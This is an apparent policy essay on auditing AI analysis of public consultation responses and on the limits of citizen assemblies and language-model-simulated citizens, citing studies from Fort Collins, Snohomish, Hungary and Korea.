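Before the consultation opens, the city announces which model and version it will use, how the model will label messages and which checks will follow. Publishing the model's exact instructions at this stage could help an attacker rehearse, so the city can instead publish a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word, and release the instructions after the deadline. Anyone can then confirm that officials didn't rewrite them after seeing the messages.

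**Human coding of a random sample.** Officials label 300 random messages without seeing the model's labels. If they find that the model missed no points in these messages, they can be 95% confident that it missed points in fewer than about 1% (3/300) of all messages. But 1% of 52,000 messages is 520, and the porter's could be one of them. Officials should therefore also read a sample of the messages that the model labelled "Other" or "No Reason Given", where the UK's Consult tool made many of its mistakes.

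Suppose the first model lists 50 points and a second lists 40, with 32 on both lists. Together they have found 58. If the models miss points independently, the estimated total is 50 × 40/32, or 62.5, so both have missed about four or five. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Models trained on similar text probably overlook similar things, which would make the true number higher. The city should also shuffle the messages and run the first model again. If a point appears in only some of the runs, officials need to check it against the letters.

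**Removing a bloc.** The city repeats the analysis without the campaign's 46,000 letters. The list of points should lose only those that nobody else made. If the porter's point appears only once the letters are removed, their repetition was keeping it off the list. Opposition to the charge also falls from 96% to 67% (4,000 of the 6,000 remaining messages), which shows how much of the total depended on one organiser.

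**A right to contest.** *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) recommends showing participants how the system categorised their input and letting them flag mistakes. If the model had filed the porter's letter under "Parking", he could object, and an official could correct the list. This is the only check here that lets the writer explain what he meant. A campaign could send 10,000 objections, but officials could group them by the point said to be missing and correct the list once for each point that is.

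**A named official** reads at least one full letter for each point, signs the summary and answers for the decision. Albania's Constitutional Court applied the same principle to Diella. If nobody has to sign, the agency can blame the software, and its supplier can blame the agency's instructions.

These checks need skilled staff. Weinberg argues that most public bodies lack them and routinely waive their contractual right to audit a supplier's system. He would bar any tool that preserves dissenting and rare views less well than human analysts do. This standard is sensible, but a regulator would first have to measure how well human analysts preserve these views, which the summary benchmark described earlier didn't do. The checks are based on sound statistics, and Consult's evaluators have tried some of them, but no government seems to have applied all six to one consultation.

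### Excluded people, chosen questions and unanswered letters

Random selection leaves out almost everyone. The 20 delegates in Fort Collins deliberated for 30 hours, according to the City of Fort Collins' *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025), and the council had set aside $150,000 for the nonprofit that ran the process. At $7,500 per delegate, a city can't give many residents the same experience. The delegates called for a mix of uses on the Hughes site, New America's *The People’s Plan for Hughes* reports, but residents who weren't selected had no vote in the assembly, however strongly they felt about the idea.

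One reply is that cheaper methods can include more people. In Governing's *Safeguarding Democracy from Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Kull and JP Thomas propose briefed surveys, in which up to several thousand verified citizens read about a proposal online and weigh arguments that experts from both sides have reviewed. Kull runs the programme that developed the method, so his praise of it isn't independent, but the larger sample does reduce the margin of error. Another reply is that people outside the sample can still use the open channel.

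Whether excluded people accept the result is a separate matter. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, studied Fort Collins and two other American cases and concluded that such bodies are hard to make representative and accountable, but that people are willing to accept their decisions. Kalayci and colleagues cite research that links acceptance to seeing the participants as "people like me", which is another reason to balance panels by political views.

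A lottery also doesn't limit the power of whoever writes the question. Culver City, California, asked its 60 assembly members how to increase public participation in the budget process (Culver City, 2026). They could recommend more participation, but the city didn't ask them whether the budget itself was any good. Organisers have similar power over briefing material, since the Stanford platform suggests only arguments they have approved.

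Governments can abuse this power. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes how the Hungarian government organised Voks 2025, a consultation on Ukraine's accession to the EU, in a matter of weeks. It argues that Viktor Orbán used the consultation to manufacture a mandate for a position he already held. Voks 2025 didn't choose participants by lottery, but a random sample would have been asked the same question.

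The open channel can help set the agenda. In Central Oregon, a poll and conversations with more than 400 residents came before the choice of topic, and Camden started with a broad question about care. A panel could also have the right to add options or reject the question. These are reasonable safeguards, but the evidence for them is still mostly descriptions of what organisers did. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) suggests checking the briefing more directly, by testing the material and any AI assistant on real people before the consultation starts.

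If a survey measures preferences, officials may stop taking the open channel seriously. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation ran the Snohomish assembly, told The Herald that people who attend ordinary public meetings often get no feedback on whether they had any effect. Assemblies can have the same problem. Members of the Snohomish assembly approved 35 recommendations. Councillors told KNKX they would consider them, but the county doesn't have to adopt any.

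The best reply is to require a public answer to every significant point. US agencies already have this duty under notice and comment, where specific points seem to count for more than volume. A city can adopt the same duty voluntarily, though courts may not enforce it. The city can also pass the open channel's results to the panel, as Fort Collins did when it gave its delegates earlier public input (*Civic Assembly Begins Deliberations on Future of Hughes Site*, 2025).

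### Why simulated citizens can't stand in for the public

Using AI to simulate citizens could seemingly avoid refusals, dropouts and most of the cost. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) describes a study of 50 uses of AI in public participation by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The study lists simulation as one of nine types, though comment analysis, chatbots and translation are more common.

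In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated citizens match real ones. They gave a recent OpenAI model 640 Korean personas and asked it eight policy questions from national surveys. Its answers differed from the public's by an average of 31 percentage points. On one question about work and family, every persona chose an option that 61% of real people preferred. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed that one demographic group favoured an option more than another did, the personas got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51.

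The researchers then recreated a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 simulated people on the records of actual survey respondents and ran the experiment with six models. At the start, 57% of the real panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction, while the simulated figures ranged from 29% to 89%. Support barely moved during the real discussion, from 59.3% to 59.2%, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction.

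The simulated discussions looked convincing because participants responded to one another, gave reasons for both sides and often changed their minds. But results were similar when each participant talked only to itself, so other participants' arguments didn't cause most of the changes. The real panel had three days with experts and moderators, while the models had summaries and three rounds of debate. That might explain why the discussions ended differently, but not why five of the six models' estimates of opinion were wrong before the discussions began.

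Gudiño-Rosero's results were more encouraging. He trained models on the choices volunteers made between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, then used the models' predictions to supplement random samples. This estimated overall preferences more accurately than the samples alone. His results are compatible with Jang's because his models learned from real answers to similar questions, while Jang's models had to infer opinions from personal details. A model may therefore be useful as a supplement to a real sample, but it can't yet replace one.

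Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments that officials should consider, although they haven't tested how well this covers the public's real concerns. This method would suit the open channel, where a good point is useful whoever or whatever produced it. It would not suit measuring preferences or obtaining consent, because even a perfect simulation would only predict what people would accept. A government that relied on it would be imposing a decision on residents who had never heard the arguments or had a chance to refuse.
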